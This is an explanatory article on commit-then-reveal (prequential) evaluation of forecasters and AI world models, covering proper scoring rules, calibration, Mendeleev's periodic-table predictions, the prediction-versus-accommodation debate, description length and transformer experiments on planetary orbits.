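# Commit-then-reveal evaluation as a test of world models in AI

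## How commit-then-reveal evaluation works

Commit-then-reveal evaluation tests a forecaster, human or machine, on a series of outcomes. The forecaster states a probability for each outcome before seeing it, and a formula scores that probability once the outcome is revealed. Meteorologists have long judged weather forecasts in roughly this way, and AI researchers now apply the procedure to language models and other learning systems. A system that has read a complete record can often explain fluently why things went as they did, but researchers worry that its explanation may be little use for predicting the next case. Requiring the forecast first seems to separate systems that model how something works from systems that only describe it well afterwards. It is harder than it first appears to establish whether the procedure does this, and whether it does so better than a test that shows the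 whole record at once.

### The protocol

The statistician Philip Dawid, in *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, a set of lecture slides, lays out the steps for any record whose items come in some order:

1. The examiner shows the forecaster the history so far, items 1 to *i*.
2. The forecaster issues a forecast for item *i* + 1, and the examiner records it. Nobody can change it after this point.
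3. The examiner reveals item *i* + 1.
4. A scoring formula compares forecast and outcome, and the examiner adds the result to a running total.
5. Item *i* + 1 joins the history, and the cycle starts again.

The rest of the method depends on a rule that Dawid calls "no peeping". After the last item, the examiner judges the whole sequence of forecasts against the whole sequence of outcomes, either by an absolute standard or by comparison with a rival forecaster.

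The forecaster learns the true outcome after every item, so each forecast is a one-step prediction, and a mistake on item 5 does not corrupt the history for item 6. A rollout is harder because the system predicts many steps ahead using its own predictions as input, so small errors can build up. Early forecasts also count as much as late ones, so the total score reflects how fast the system learned as well as how much it knew by the end.

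### One record, two tests

A whole-context benchmark gives the system the complete record at once and asks it to describe the record, explain it or answer questions about it. Suppose a lamp on a box flashes once a minute, and the record shows nine flashes: red, green, green, red, green, green, red, green, green. Two systems, A and B, take both kinds of test.

In the whole-context version, the examiner prints all nine flashes and asks for the rule. A and B both answer "one red, then two greens, repeating" and get full marks.

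In the commit-then-reveal version, each system must give a probability of green before every flash. System A gives 0.5 for the first six flashes. It has then seen the cycle twice, and it gives 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 for the last three. System B doesn't detect the cycle while the flashes are arriving, so it gives 0.5 every time. The penalty for each forecast is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with green as 1 and red as 0. A receives six penalties of 0.25 and three of 0.01, for a total of 1.53. B receives nine penalties of 0.25, for a total of 2.25, so this test separates two systems that tied on the first one.

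Suppose the tenth flash is green when the cycle predicted red. A had given green a probability of 0.1, so it takes a penalty of 0.81, more than half its total penalty from the first nine flashes. A system that sees all ten flashes together can describe them as "three cycles, then a break" and take no penalty.

The example is a little unfair to whole-context benchmarks, because an examiner could print nine flashes and ask for the tenth. But that would be a commit-then-reveal test with a single item, since the two kinds of test differ in whether the material the system has seen already contains the answer. B's correct description also took skill, though finding a pattern in a finished record is a different skill from using the pattern to predict what comes next.

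Cross-validation is another common way for statisticians to guard against explaining what they have already seen. They hide part of the data, fit a model to the rest, and test it on the hidden part, then repeat this for each part in turn. But these tests are not independent, as Dawid points out in *Prequential Analysis*, a tutorial for a machine-learning conference, because item 3 helps to forecast item 8 and item 8 later helps to forecast item 3. Sequential forecasting uses only earlier outcomes to predict later ones and, as *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* adds, predicts each outcome exactly once. This does not settle whether a successful prediction deserves more credit than an equally good fit made afterwards, a dispute in which Mendeleev's predicted elements are the usual example.

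### Dawid's prequential principle

In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (Vovk and Shafer, 2023), Dawid traces his interest in testing probabilities to twice-yearly meetings between statisticians and senior doctors at the Royal College of Physicians. The scoring methods came from meteorology, which he found "much more sensible" about testing probabilities than his own profession. He made the case for the general approach in *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984), an article for the Royal Statistical Society's 150th anniversary. The word "prequential" combines "predictive" (or "probabilistic") and "sequential".

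The core idea is to judge a forecaster only by the forecasts it issued and the outcomes that followed. Dawid and Vovk call this the weak prequential principle in *Prequential probability* (1999). Any measure of agreement between the forecaster and the world must not depend on the strategy, if there was one, that produced the forecasts.

A two-day weather example shows how a criterion can violate the principle. Forecasters C and D both give a 0.5 chance of rain on Monday. After a wet Monday, both would give 0.8 for Tuesday, but after a dry Monday, C would give 0.2 and D would give 0.6. Monday turns out wet, so both issue the same forecasts, 0.5 and 0.8. On Sunday night, however, C's probability of rain on Tuesday, averaged over a wet and a dry Monday, was 0.5, while D's was 0.7. A criterion that compared outcomes with those Sunday-night averages could rank C and D differently even though they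 issued identical forecasts. Dawid and Vovk's first example of a violation is a criterion of this type.

The restriction is sensible because it keeps the examiner from penalizing forecasts for an ugly method or rewarding them for an elegant theory. It also lets a weather office, a neural network and a gambler with a hunch compete on equal terms. In the slides, Dawid calls the approach "black-box" and says it does not consider what might have happened in other circumstances. But C's and D's plans for a dry Monday are a large part of what anyone would mean by their understanding of the weather, and the principle excludes them from the assessment. It was designed for grading forecasts, and using it to grade understanding requires a further argument.

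Dawid told his interviewers, Vovk and Shafer, that it is "a rather vague principle", closer to a meta-principle, and that he doubted many people besides the two of them had changed what they do because of it.

### Scores that reward honesty

The test needs a formula for step 4, and a careless choice will teach forecasters to misreport. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote from the US Weather Bureau that forecast verification had been controversial for more than half a century, largely because nobody could agree on a scale of goodness. The score that now carries his name is, for a yes-or-no event, the squared difference between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *x*, where *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

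Brier score = (*p* − *x*)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and lower is again better. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it does not. The two scores differ most for extreme forecasts. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, but the log penalty is infinite when something occurs that the forecaster gave probability zero.

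Both are proper scoring rules. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) presents the idea as a game against Nature in which you quote a probability distribution, Nature reveals the value, and you receive a penalty that depends on both. The rule is proper if quoting the distribution you believe minimizes your expected penalty under that distribution, and strictly proper if every other quote gives a higher expected penalty.

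The Brier case takes one line of algebra. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has probability 0.7 and reports *q*. It expects to pay (1 − *q*)² with probability 0.7 and *q*² with probability 0.3:

0.7(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*² = 0.21 + (*q* − 0.7)²

The 0.21 comes from the weather's uncertainty and is the same for every report. The second term is the added penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only at *q* = 0.7. Reporting 1 gives an expected penalty of 0.30, and reporting 0.5 gives 0.25. Under the log score, the honest report also has the lowest expected penalty, at 0.61, compared with 0.76 for a report of 0.9 and infinity for a report of 1.

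The plain distance between *p* and *x* is not a proper score, though it looks just as reasonable. With a belief of 0.7, the honest report has an expected penalty of 0.42, while a report of 1 has an expected penalty of 0.30. A forecaster trying to minimize the penalty will therefore round every belief to 0 or 1. For this reason, Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat properness as essential in any serious forecast evaluation. They also show that it is easily lost. Many meteorologists rescale a score against a simple reference forecast to get a "skill score", which is generally improper even when the original score was proper.

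Average scores are directly comparable only when the forecasters faced the same questions. Some places and seasons have more predictable weather than others, so a weather forecaster's lower penalty may reflect an easier set of days. The same caution applies to any ranking of AI forecasters.

Log score penalties add up across forecasts, and adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities. Dawid shows that the total log score of a fully specified model therefore equals the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the entire record. Forecaster C gave 0.5 and then 0.8 to two wet days, and the two penalties sum to 0.92, which is also the penalty for the single number 0.4. A model that was complete before the data arrived gets the same total whether the examiner reveals the items one at a time or all together. The sequential procedure matters for systems that adjust themselves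 to the data. A system that tunes its settings to the full record can use item 9 to account for item 2. Under commit-then-reveal, it has to forecast item 2 with the settings it had at the time, and an over-elaborate rule that fits the past too closely starts to lose points on the next item.

### Why calibration is not enough

A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. To check this, the examiner groups the forecasts by stated probability and counts how often the event happened in each group. *Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014) reproduces a well-known example from Dawid's work, which covers 2,820 twelve-hour forecasts by one Chicago weather forecaster between 1972 and 1976. The stated probabilities matched the observed frequencies closely enough to leave little doubt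 about the quality of the forecasting.

With fewer forecasts, the examiner must allow for chance. Suppose only 55 of 100 forecasts at 0.7 come true, when 70 were expected. One test that Dawid describes divides the difference, −15, by the square root of the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over all the forecasts. Here that sum is 21 and its square root is about 4.6, so the result is −3.3. For a calibrated forecaster, this ratio follows a standard normal distribution over a long run, and a value this far from zero would occur about once in a thousand tries. The calculation uses only forecasts and outcomes, as the prequential principle requires.

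Calibration alone is a weak requirement, though. If the outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 1, a forecaster that gives a 0.5 probability of 1 every time is perfectly calibrated, because half of the outcomes are 1. But it is useless, because it gives the same forecast before every 0 as before every 1. A second forecaster that has learned the alternation and predicts 0, 1, 0, 1 is also perfectly calibrated, so calibration doesn't distinguish the two.

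The Brier score distinguishes the two forecasters, averaging 0.25 for the constant 0.5 and 0 for the alternating forecast. Meteorologists break the average Brier score into miscalibration, minus resolution, plus a term that depends only on how uncertain the outcomes were. Resolution is the extent to which outcomes differ when the forecasts differ. Both forecasters have zero miscalibration, but the constant 0.5 has no resolution and the alternating forecast has the maximum possible. Gneiting and Raftery describe the aim as making forecasts as sharp, meaning as concentrated, as calibration allows. Their usual example of calibration without sharpness is the climatological forecast, which repeats the historical average for the date.

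The same gap appears in current work on language-model agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) score an agent's stated chance of eventual success at every step of a task. They prove that a popular calibration measure can give the same score to a truthful forecaster and to one that has replaced its forecasts with group averages, which discards the information that distinguished likely successes from likely failures. Measures based only on ranking have the opposite flaw, because they give a perfect score to an agent that ranks its tasks correctly by chance of success but is wildly overconfident about all of them.

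An examiner can make calibration stricter by also requiring it on subsets of items, each chosen by a rule that uses only earlier information, such as "every second item". On the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, a constant forecast of 0.5 is calibrated overall but fails on the even-numbered items, where the outcome is always 1. Dawid and Vovk cite an earlier result of Dawid's that if two forecasters both pass on sufficiently many such subsets, their forecasts must eventually agree. That theorem applies to infinitely long sequences, whereas an AI benchmark has perhaps a few hundred questions, and its designers must decide which subsets to check.

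### Two senses of "world model"

AI researchers use "world model" in at least two senses. The narrow sense is a good predictor of what comes next. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces this usage to reinforcement learning, where a world model is a learned function from the current state and action to the next state, along with a predictor of the reward. The fuller sense is an internal account of a system's states and the laws by which they change, which an AI can use on questions other than the one it was trained on. The survey's examples include planning and counterfactual questions about what would have happened under different conditions.

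*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, similarly distinguishes prediction from understanding and says each needs its own kind of evaluation. Prediction should be judged by whether forward simulation is accurate and stable, and understanding by whether the learned state helps with control, explanation and intervention. The team puts understanding first, arguing that a system can generate plausible futures and still fail once somebody has to act on them.

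The lamp box shows how the two can differ. Suppose a wheel with three slots (red, green, green) drives the lamp. System E tracks the wheel's position. System F stores a table: after green and green comes red, after green and red comes green, and after red and green comes green. If nobody disturbs the box, the systems make identical forecasts and get identical scores, however long the test runs. Suppose someone then nudges the wheel forward one slot just after a red flash and tells both systems. E predicts one green and then red. F predicts two greens, because its table has no entry for a nudge.

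Whether a commit-then-reveal score measures a world model depends on what "world model" means. If it means a good predictor of the next item, the score measures it directly, at least for the kinds of items in the test. If it means an account of states and laws that transfers to new questions, the score is indirect evidence, and its strength depends on how many systems like F could have earned the same score.

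### When the outcome comes to exist

Every version of the test hides the outcome from the forecaster, but what keeps it hidden depends on when the outcome occurs.

For a live forecast, the examiner records the probabilities before the event happens, when the answer does not yet exist in any document or search result. The disadvantage is that a question about next spring's election can't be scored until next spring, and by then the developer may have replaced the system that answered it.

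In a backtest, or replay of past events, researchers ask the system questions whose answers already exist and tell it to use only what people knew at some earlier date. They can cover months of history in an afternoon and repeat the test with each new model. But the answers are hidden only from the system, and they may leak to it through, for instance, its training data or a search result.

In a simulated world, a program generates the outcome, often after the forecast is submitted, so the system can't have read about it in a news report. Results come as quickly as the program runs. The examiner also knows the true rules and can restart the program from the same state with one thing changed, which is impossible with real events. The examiner can then compare what a forecaster like D would have predicted after a dry Monday, or F after a nudge, with what would have happened in the simulated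 world. But the designer wrote the rules, which are often much simpler than those of any market or election, so mastering them doesn't show that a system can do the same in a setting where nobody wrote the rules.

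## Mendeleev's predicted elements: does advance prediction count for more than a later fit?

Commit-then-reveal evaluation assumes that a correct forecast is better evidence than an equally good fit made afterwards. Philosophers have argued about this since the nineteenth century. William Whewell thought that a theory which correctly predicted a surprising result could not have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill thought that such successes mainly impressed "the ignorant vulgar", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018). Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table involved a good deal of both prediction and "accommodation", the philosophers' term for fitting a theory to known facts.

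### What Mendeleev predicted

By the mid-nineteenth century, chemists knew more than 60 elements and had measured many of their properties, but saw no obvious order in them. Mendeleev found that when he arranged the elements by atomic weight, their chemical properties recurred at intervals. The pattern held only if he left some places empty, and he concluded that these belonged to undiscovered elements. His 1869 table has question marks at atomic weights 45, 68 and 70. In 1871 he named the three missing elements eka-boron, eka-aluminium and eka-silicon ("eka" is Sanskrit for "one") and described them at length. Chemists found eka-aluminium in 1875, eka-boron in 1879 and eka-silicon in 1886, and called them gallium, scandium and germanium.

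*Mendeleev's predictions* (Stewart, 2018) explains that Mendeleev estimated the properties of a missing element by interpolating from related elements in its group and from its neighbors in the table. Eka-silicon belonged between silicon, with an atomic weight of 28, and tin, at 118. The midpoint is 73. Mendeleev also took the neighboring elements into account and predicted 72. In an 1889 lecture to the Chemical Society in London, he acknowledged that he did not know why the properties recurred.

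| Property | Eka-aluminium, predicted | Gallium, modern value | Eka-silicon, predicted | Germanium, modern value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic weight | 68 | 69.7 | 72 | 72.6 |
| Density (g/cm³) | 6.0 | 5.91 | 5.5 | 5.32 |
| Density of oxide (g/cm³) | 5.5 | 5.88 | 4.7 | 4.23 |
| Chloride | volatile | volatile | boils below 100 °C | boils at 86.5 °C |

Most of these predictions are impressively close. The worst is for the density of germanium's oxide, which is 11% too high, but the error was not apparent at the time. In *The Periodic Law of the Chemical Elements*, the published text of the London lecture, Mendeleev reported that germanium's discoverer, Clemens Winkler, had measured the oxide's density as 4.703.

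In 1869 Mendeleev wrote that tellurium's atomic weight had to lie between 123 and 126 and could not be 128. Twenty years later he told his London audience that the chemist Bohuslav Brauner had found a value near 125. The modern value is 127.6. Fixing a forecast in advance stops the forecaster from adjusting it to the outcome, but a well-known forecast can still influence how the outcome is measured. Even an honest chemist who expects 125 may stop looking for errors after getting that result. Dellsén (2021), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, uses a related worry to argue that accommodation is in one respect better evidence than prediction. People who know a prediction can manipulate or fabricate data to match it, and they have less opportunity to do so when the data came first.

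Whether a prediction counts as correct can also depend on its wording. Scerri and Worrall (2001), in *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, count gallium's melting point among Mendeleev's errors, because he expected it to fall between those of indium and aluminium, but gallium melts at 30 °C, far below both. Other tabulations record his prediction only as "low", which was correct.

### The predictions that failed

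Popular accounts usually mention only the three famous elements, but Stewart discusses a fuller list by the chemist and philosopher Eric Scerri, with eight successes and seven failures. The other five successes are technetium, rhenium, polonium, francium and protactinium. Five of the failures had predicted weights between 140 and 175, in the part of the table where the lanthanides belong. Mendeleev never managed to place this family of similar metals. The last two failures were coronium and the ether, the substance that physicists then thought carried light. Mendeleev took both to be elements lighter than hydrogen. At one point he calculated a weight of 0.17 for the ether by extrapolating the ratios between the weights of the noble gases, and in 1904 he wrote that it seemed impossible to deny that such light elements existed.

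Scerri and Worrall attribute Mendeleev's reputation for consistent success to selection bias. Stewart is more lenient. He treats the five lanthanide failures as one repeated mistake, and sets aside the ether and coronium because Mendeleev's reasoning about them had no connection to the properties of any known element. Grouping the five failures is reasonable because forecasts that share an assumption tend to fail together. But such forecasts also tend to succeed together, so some of Mendeleev's successes should be discounted in the same way.

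Mendeleev gave no probabilities, so his predictions can't be scored properly. Suppose he had given all 15 a probability of 0.9. His average Brier score would be 0.38, worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 0.5 every time. On the three famous elements alone, it would be 0.01. If he had said 0.9 for those three, which he worked out over ten pages, and 0.5 for the rest, his average would be 0.20. His record could look excellent or poor depending on which predictions the examiner counts and how confident Mendeleev was in each. A commit-then-reveal test fixes both before anyone knows the outcomes.

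### Maher's argument for prediction

Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, uses Mendeleev to defend the special value of prediction. As he tells the story, chemists were skeptical of the missing elements until gallium was discovered, and after scandium they expected to find the third, eka-silicon. Yet the evidence for eka-silicon had hardly grown, from 62 known elements in 1871 to 64 after scandium. Maher concludes that chemists were impressed because Mendeleev had predicted gallium and scandium.

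He explains why they might have been right with a thought experiment. Someone watches 99 tosses of an ordinary-looking coin, reads the results back, and adds that the hundredth will be heads. Most people would put the chance of heads at about one half. Someone else writes down the same 100 results before any toss, and the first 99 come out as written. Most people would then bet heavily on heads for the hundredth.

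The 99 matches are evidence of a method for predicting the coin only if the person made the predictions before the tosses. Suppose an observer starts by allowing one chance in a million that the person can predict this coin perfectly, and otherwise assumes guesswork. A guesser gets 99 tosses right with probability 1 in 2⁹⁹, or about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so 99 correct predictions raise the odds in favor of a perfect method to about 6 × 10²³ to 1. But anyone can read back results they have just watched, with or without a method, so for the first person the chance stays at one in a million.

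Maher proves a general version of this result under a list of assumptions, and he acknowledges that it can fail without them. For example, a run of successes adds nothing if the observer already knows how reliable the method is.

In the philosopher Marc Lange's version of the experiment, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. The person who watched them then seems about as likely to be right about the next toss as the person who predicted them. On Lange's account, the visible pattern supports a forecast of the next toss, whoever makes it. A random-looking record supports a forecast only if somebody predicted it in advance, because that success suggests a connection that the observer has missed.

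### The replies to Maher

The history only partly supports Maher's argument. Scerri and Worrall note that his only evidence that chemists changed their minds is the Davy Medal, which the Royal Society awarded to Mendeleev in 1882. Mendeleev shared the medal with Lothar Meyer, who had essentially the same table but had predicted no new elements. The citation praises the "marvellous regularity" of the known elements and doesn't mention new ones. But Scerri and Worrall also quote the chemist William Crookes, who wrote in 1877 that the discovery of eka-silicon would throw light on the theory, so at least one prominent chemist treated the prediction as a test.

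Scerri and Worrall's sharper objection concerns gallium. Its discoverer, Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran, did not know of Mendeleev's prediction and could just as well have found the element six years earlier. Mendeleev would then have had to fit his table to gallium instead of predicting it. They find it "frankly bizarre" to suppose that gallium would have supported the table significantly less in that case.

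Howson (2007), in *Reply to Hudson*, restates the answer that he and Allan Franklin gave Maher in 1991. They accept Maher's verdict on the coin but deny that Mendeleev's case resembles it. In the coin example, we want to know whether a person has a reliable method, and reading back 99 known results does not test that. In Mendeleev's case, there is a stated theory to test. The periodic law implies that an element like gallium exists, whether chemists find it before or after anyone writes down the law. If such an element would be unlikely to exist were the law false, finding it supports the law in either order.

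Much of the disagreement depends on what is being tested. Maher's argument is strongest for a forecaster whose method nobody can inspect, and Howson and Franklin's is strongest for a theory written out in full. Howson does find an advantage in prediction, but he attributes it to the theory's rigidity, not to whether the prediction came before the result. For example, two hypotheses might each start with a probability of 0.1. One implies a particular result outright, and the other has an adjustable constant that its author can set to match whichever result appears. If the result had a probability of 0.2 beforehand, then under a mild independence assumption, observing it raises the probability of the rigid hypothesis to 0.5, while the adjusted hypothesis ends up with only the 0.1 that its adjustable version started with.

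Even a perfect record of predictions adds little support to a hypothesis that is implausible enough to begin with. Howson imagines so many computers, each printing a different string of heads and tails, that one is certain to match the 99 tosses, though none has any way to predict coin tosses.

### Overfitting, measured on eight tosses

Hitchcock and Sober suggest in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that accommodation, or building a theory to fit data already known, is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. An overfitted theory matches the data so closely that it also fits their random errors. They imagine two scientists. Annie Accommodator builds her theory from all the data, while Penny Predictor builds hers from part of the data and then predicts the rest accurately. How the scientists built their theories doesn't matter if both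 arrive at the same one, or if an examiner can calculate from the theories themselves how well each balances fit against complexity. Penny's success matters when the examiner can't see the theories or how the scientists built them, because an overfitted theory would probably have done badly on the data she had not used.

A coin that lands heads in 6 of 8 tosses gives a numerical example. The log score with base-2 logarithms measures penalties in bits. A fair-coin model gives each outcome a probability of one half, so its penalty is 1 bit per toss, or 8 bits in total. An analyst who has seen all eight tosses can reduce the total to 6.49 bits by setting the probability of heads to 0.75, which gives a penalty of 0.415 bits for each head and 2 bits for each tail. This 1.51-bit improvement is weaker evidence of bias than it appears, because the analyst chose 0.75 to fit the same tosses.

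Laplace's rule is a way of learning the bias without looking ahead. After *n* tosses with *h* heads, it gives the next head a probability of (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Suppose the tosses come in this order:

| Toss | Result | Probability given to that result | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | 1/2 | 1.000 |
| 2 | heads | 2/3 | 0.585 |
| 3 | tails | 1/4 | 2.000 |
| 4 | heads | 3/5 | 0.737 |
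| 5 | heads | 4/6 | 0.585 |
| 6 | heads | 5/7 | 0.485 |
| 7 | tails | 2/8 | 2.000 |
| 8 | heads | 6/9 | 0.585 |
| All | | 1/252 | 7.977 |

Any other order of six heads and two tails gives the same total, 7.98 bits. The saving over the fair coin is now 0.02 bits, down from 1.51 with hindsight. That seems about right, because a fair coin gives six or more heads in 14% of eight-toss runs. With more evidence of bias, a larger share of the saving remains. For 60 heads in 80 tosses, the saving is 15.1 bits with hindsight and 12.0 with Laplace's rule.

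Hitchcock and Sober measure the risk of overfitting with a formula from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. It takes the log probability of the data under the best-fitting version of a model and subtracts *k*, the number of adjustable parameters. The formula uses natural logarithms, so it subtracts 1.44 bits for each parameter. For the same eight tosses, subtracting this amount for the hindsight model's one parameter reduces its saving from 1.51 bits to 0.07, close to the 0.02 from Laplace's rule.

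An examiner who sees the whole record at once can therefore reach nearly the same verdict by penalizing the adjustable number. This is easy with one coin and one number, but a parameter count poorly predicts how readily a large neural network overfits, and an explanation written in English has no parameters to count. Committed forecasts are most useful in such cases, because the examiner can penalize overfitting without knowing how the system works.

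### The chain rule and description length

The eight costs in the table add up to the cost of the whole sequence because of the chain rule of probability. The probability that two things both happen is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first. Extending this to *n* outcomes gives:

P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = P(*x*₁) × P(*x*₂ | *x*₁) × … × P(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁)

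Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

−log P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = −log P(*x*₁) − log P(*x*₂ | *x*₁) − … − log P(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁)

The left side is the log score for the entire sequence, and the right side is the running total from a commit-then-reveal test. The fair-coin model, which never adapts, therefore scores 8 bits either way. It gets 1 bit for each of its eight predictions, or 8 bits for the whole sequence, which it gave a probability of 1/256.

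Laplace's rule updates its prediction after each toss, but scoring it one toss at a time adds nothing either, if somebody fixed the rule in advance. The rule is equivalent to averaging over every possible bias with equal weight, and that average gives the whole sequence a probability of 1/252 in a single calculation. The advantage of hindsight disappears because nobody may choose a bias of 0.75 after seeing the tosses. Revealing the tosses one at a time is one way to enforce that ban, especially useful when the examiner can't otherwise check which data a system has already used.

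Jorma Rissanen, the information theorist who developed the minimum description length principle, interpreted the same sum as the length of a message. An ideal code uses −log₂ *p* bits for an outcome of probability *p*. If a sender and a receiver both know Laplace's rule, the receiver can decode the first toss, update the rule, and use it to decode the next, and the whole message takes 7.98 bits. The receiver can't decode the 6.49-bit message without knowing the number 0.75, and sending that number takes extra bits. The sender could, for example, first state the number of heads, which has nine possible values and takes 3.17 bits. Saying which of the 28 possible arrangements of those heads occurred takes another 4.81 bits, which brings the total to 7.98 again.

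Rissanen's predictive version suits neural networks because it avoids transmitting their weights, which can take far more space than the data. Researchers train a network on a first batch of labeled examples, record its log score on a second batch, retrain it on both, and continue through the data. Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier did this with image classifiers in 2018 and obtained much shorter descriptions of the labels than they could by encoding the networks' weights. Memorizing a label does not improve the network's score on that example, because the researchers score its forecast before they train on the answer. However, if they try many training recipes and report only the best total, their choice of recipe reintroduces some hindsight.

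*Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions* (Halme, Poor and Koivunen, 2026) studies how to detect a change in a stream of measurements while still learning the pattern that follows it. Many earlier methods estimate the new pattern from past data and then forecast as if the estimate were exact. A forecaster who did this with a coin, copying the observed frequency, would give heads a probability of 1 after one toss that lands heads, and the first tail would bring an infinite penalty. Halme and colleagues instead use forecasts that allow for error in the estimate. They cite a result that, for normally distributed measurements with an unknown mean, widening the forecast in this way lowers the expected loss whatever the true mean is.

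*Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (Choi, 2026) addresses how large a lead must be before it counts as evidence. It compares an original forecaster with a corrected version specified before the outcomes were seen. The corrected version's lead in total log score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is the probability it gave to the observed outcomes divided by the probability the original gave them. If the original forecaster is right, the chance that this ratio ever exceeds 20, a lead of 4.32 bits, is at most 5%, however often the examiner checks and whenever the test stops. Laplace's rule leads the fair-coin model by 0.02 bits after the eight tosses and by 12.0 bits after the 80.

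The same guarantee covers rivals that update on past outcomes, as Laplace's rule does, but Choi interprets their success differently, as evidence against the original forecaster and not as confirmation of any one correction fixed in advance. Even when a fixed correction wins, its score does not identify the mechanism that produced the data. In some of Choi's calculations and synthetic experiments, a correction designed for one kind of change gained evidence from another kind.

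### Scoring the same systems both ways

To compare commit-then-reveal tests with whole-context benchmarks directly, researchers would give separate copies of the same AI systems the same records in both formats. They would then check which score better predicted how the systems did on new questions, such as what would happen after an intervention. The two tests would need to be equally difficult, because a test on which every system scores near the maximum can't show which systems are better. None of the works discussed above includes this experiment, so their case for commit-then-reveal scoring over whole-context benchmarks is based on the argument about hindsight, not on a measured difference.

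## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction without Newton's laws

Planetary motion is a good test of what a forecasting score measures, because researchers can simulate as many orbits as they like and know the law behind every one. In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Astronomers could then predict positions very accurately without knowing why the orbits had that shape. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force that also applies to much besides planets. A neural network trained only to predict positions might succeed by learning Kepler's ellipses, by learning Newton's law, or in some other way.

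### Good positions, bad forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of positions, each from a different solar system. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins about 2 million kilometers wide. The network had to give a probability to every bin in which the next coordinate might fall, and its predictions were penalized using the log score. Training was therefore a long series of committed one-step predictions.

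The network predicted orbits very accurately in solar systems it had not seen, with an R² (the share of the variation that the predictions account for) above 0.9999. That score is a little less impressive than it looks, because planets don't move far between observations. Judging by the errors that Vafa and colleagues report, repeating a planet's last position would score about 0.998. But the network's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that method's, and about 1,000 times smaller when it predicted 100 steps ahead.

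Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network (continued its training on a small new dataset) to output the gravitational force on a planet. They used the eight planets of our solar system and supplied the true force at 1% of the points. The network's predictions at the other points were poor. Next they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated solar systems, and used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to find the law its answers implied. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², the product of the two masses divided by the squared distance. The researchers found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and three did not include distance.

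These results mean that the network's force predictions followed no consistent law. They don't show that it contains five theories of gravity, because symbolic regression returns a formula for any set of numbers, including noise. The task was feasible, since a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, and averaged the two most similar known cases, recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

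That comparison is not quite fair to the network. The simple method received every mass, whereas the network had to work from positions, which do not reveal a planet's mass because it has almost no effect on the planet's path around a much heavier star. Two other results suggest that the missing masses do not fully explain the network's poor performance. In the solar-system test, Vafa and colleagues rescaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which takes the mass out of the problem, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where each body visibly moves the other and the positions reveal both masses. This time the formula was *m*₁/*e*ʳ, which is not Newton's law either.

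The researchers also gave three general-purpose language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, complete orbits of 450 positions with the force at ten of them, and asked for the force at the rest. Most of the answers were poor, though a small test from 2025 is weak evidence about newer models. The test is interesting mainly for its format, because the language models received the whole orbit at once. The transformer had passed a commit-then-reveal test on positions but failed when asked about force, which it had never had to predict. Researchers can ask about force whether they reveal the orbit step by step or all at once.

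### The inductive bias probe

A network might do badly on force for some reason peculiar to force. Vafa and colleagues therefore built a more general test, the inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some patterns over others when a few examples leave many answers open. Someone who understands Othello, for instance, will assume that a new question about a game depends on the board and not on the order in which the players reached it. The probe has five steps:

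1. Choose the world model to test for, and write down the state that it assigns to each input. In Othello the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board.
2. Make up 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. The answers in a dataset depend only on the state, but in an arbitrary way, such as a coin flip for every distinct board.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset.
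4. Collect the predictions of all 100 copies on the same new inputs.
5. Compare the predictions for pairs of inputs. Two inputs with the same state should get the same prediction, and two inputs with different states should often get different ones.

For yes-or-no answers, the last step gives two numbers:

respecting state = P(same prediction | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

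Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. The probe needs both because a network that answered "yes" to everything would respect state perfectly without distinguishing any state from another.

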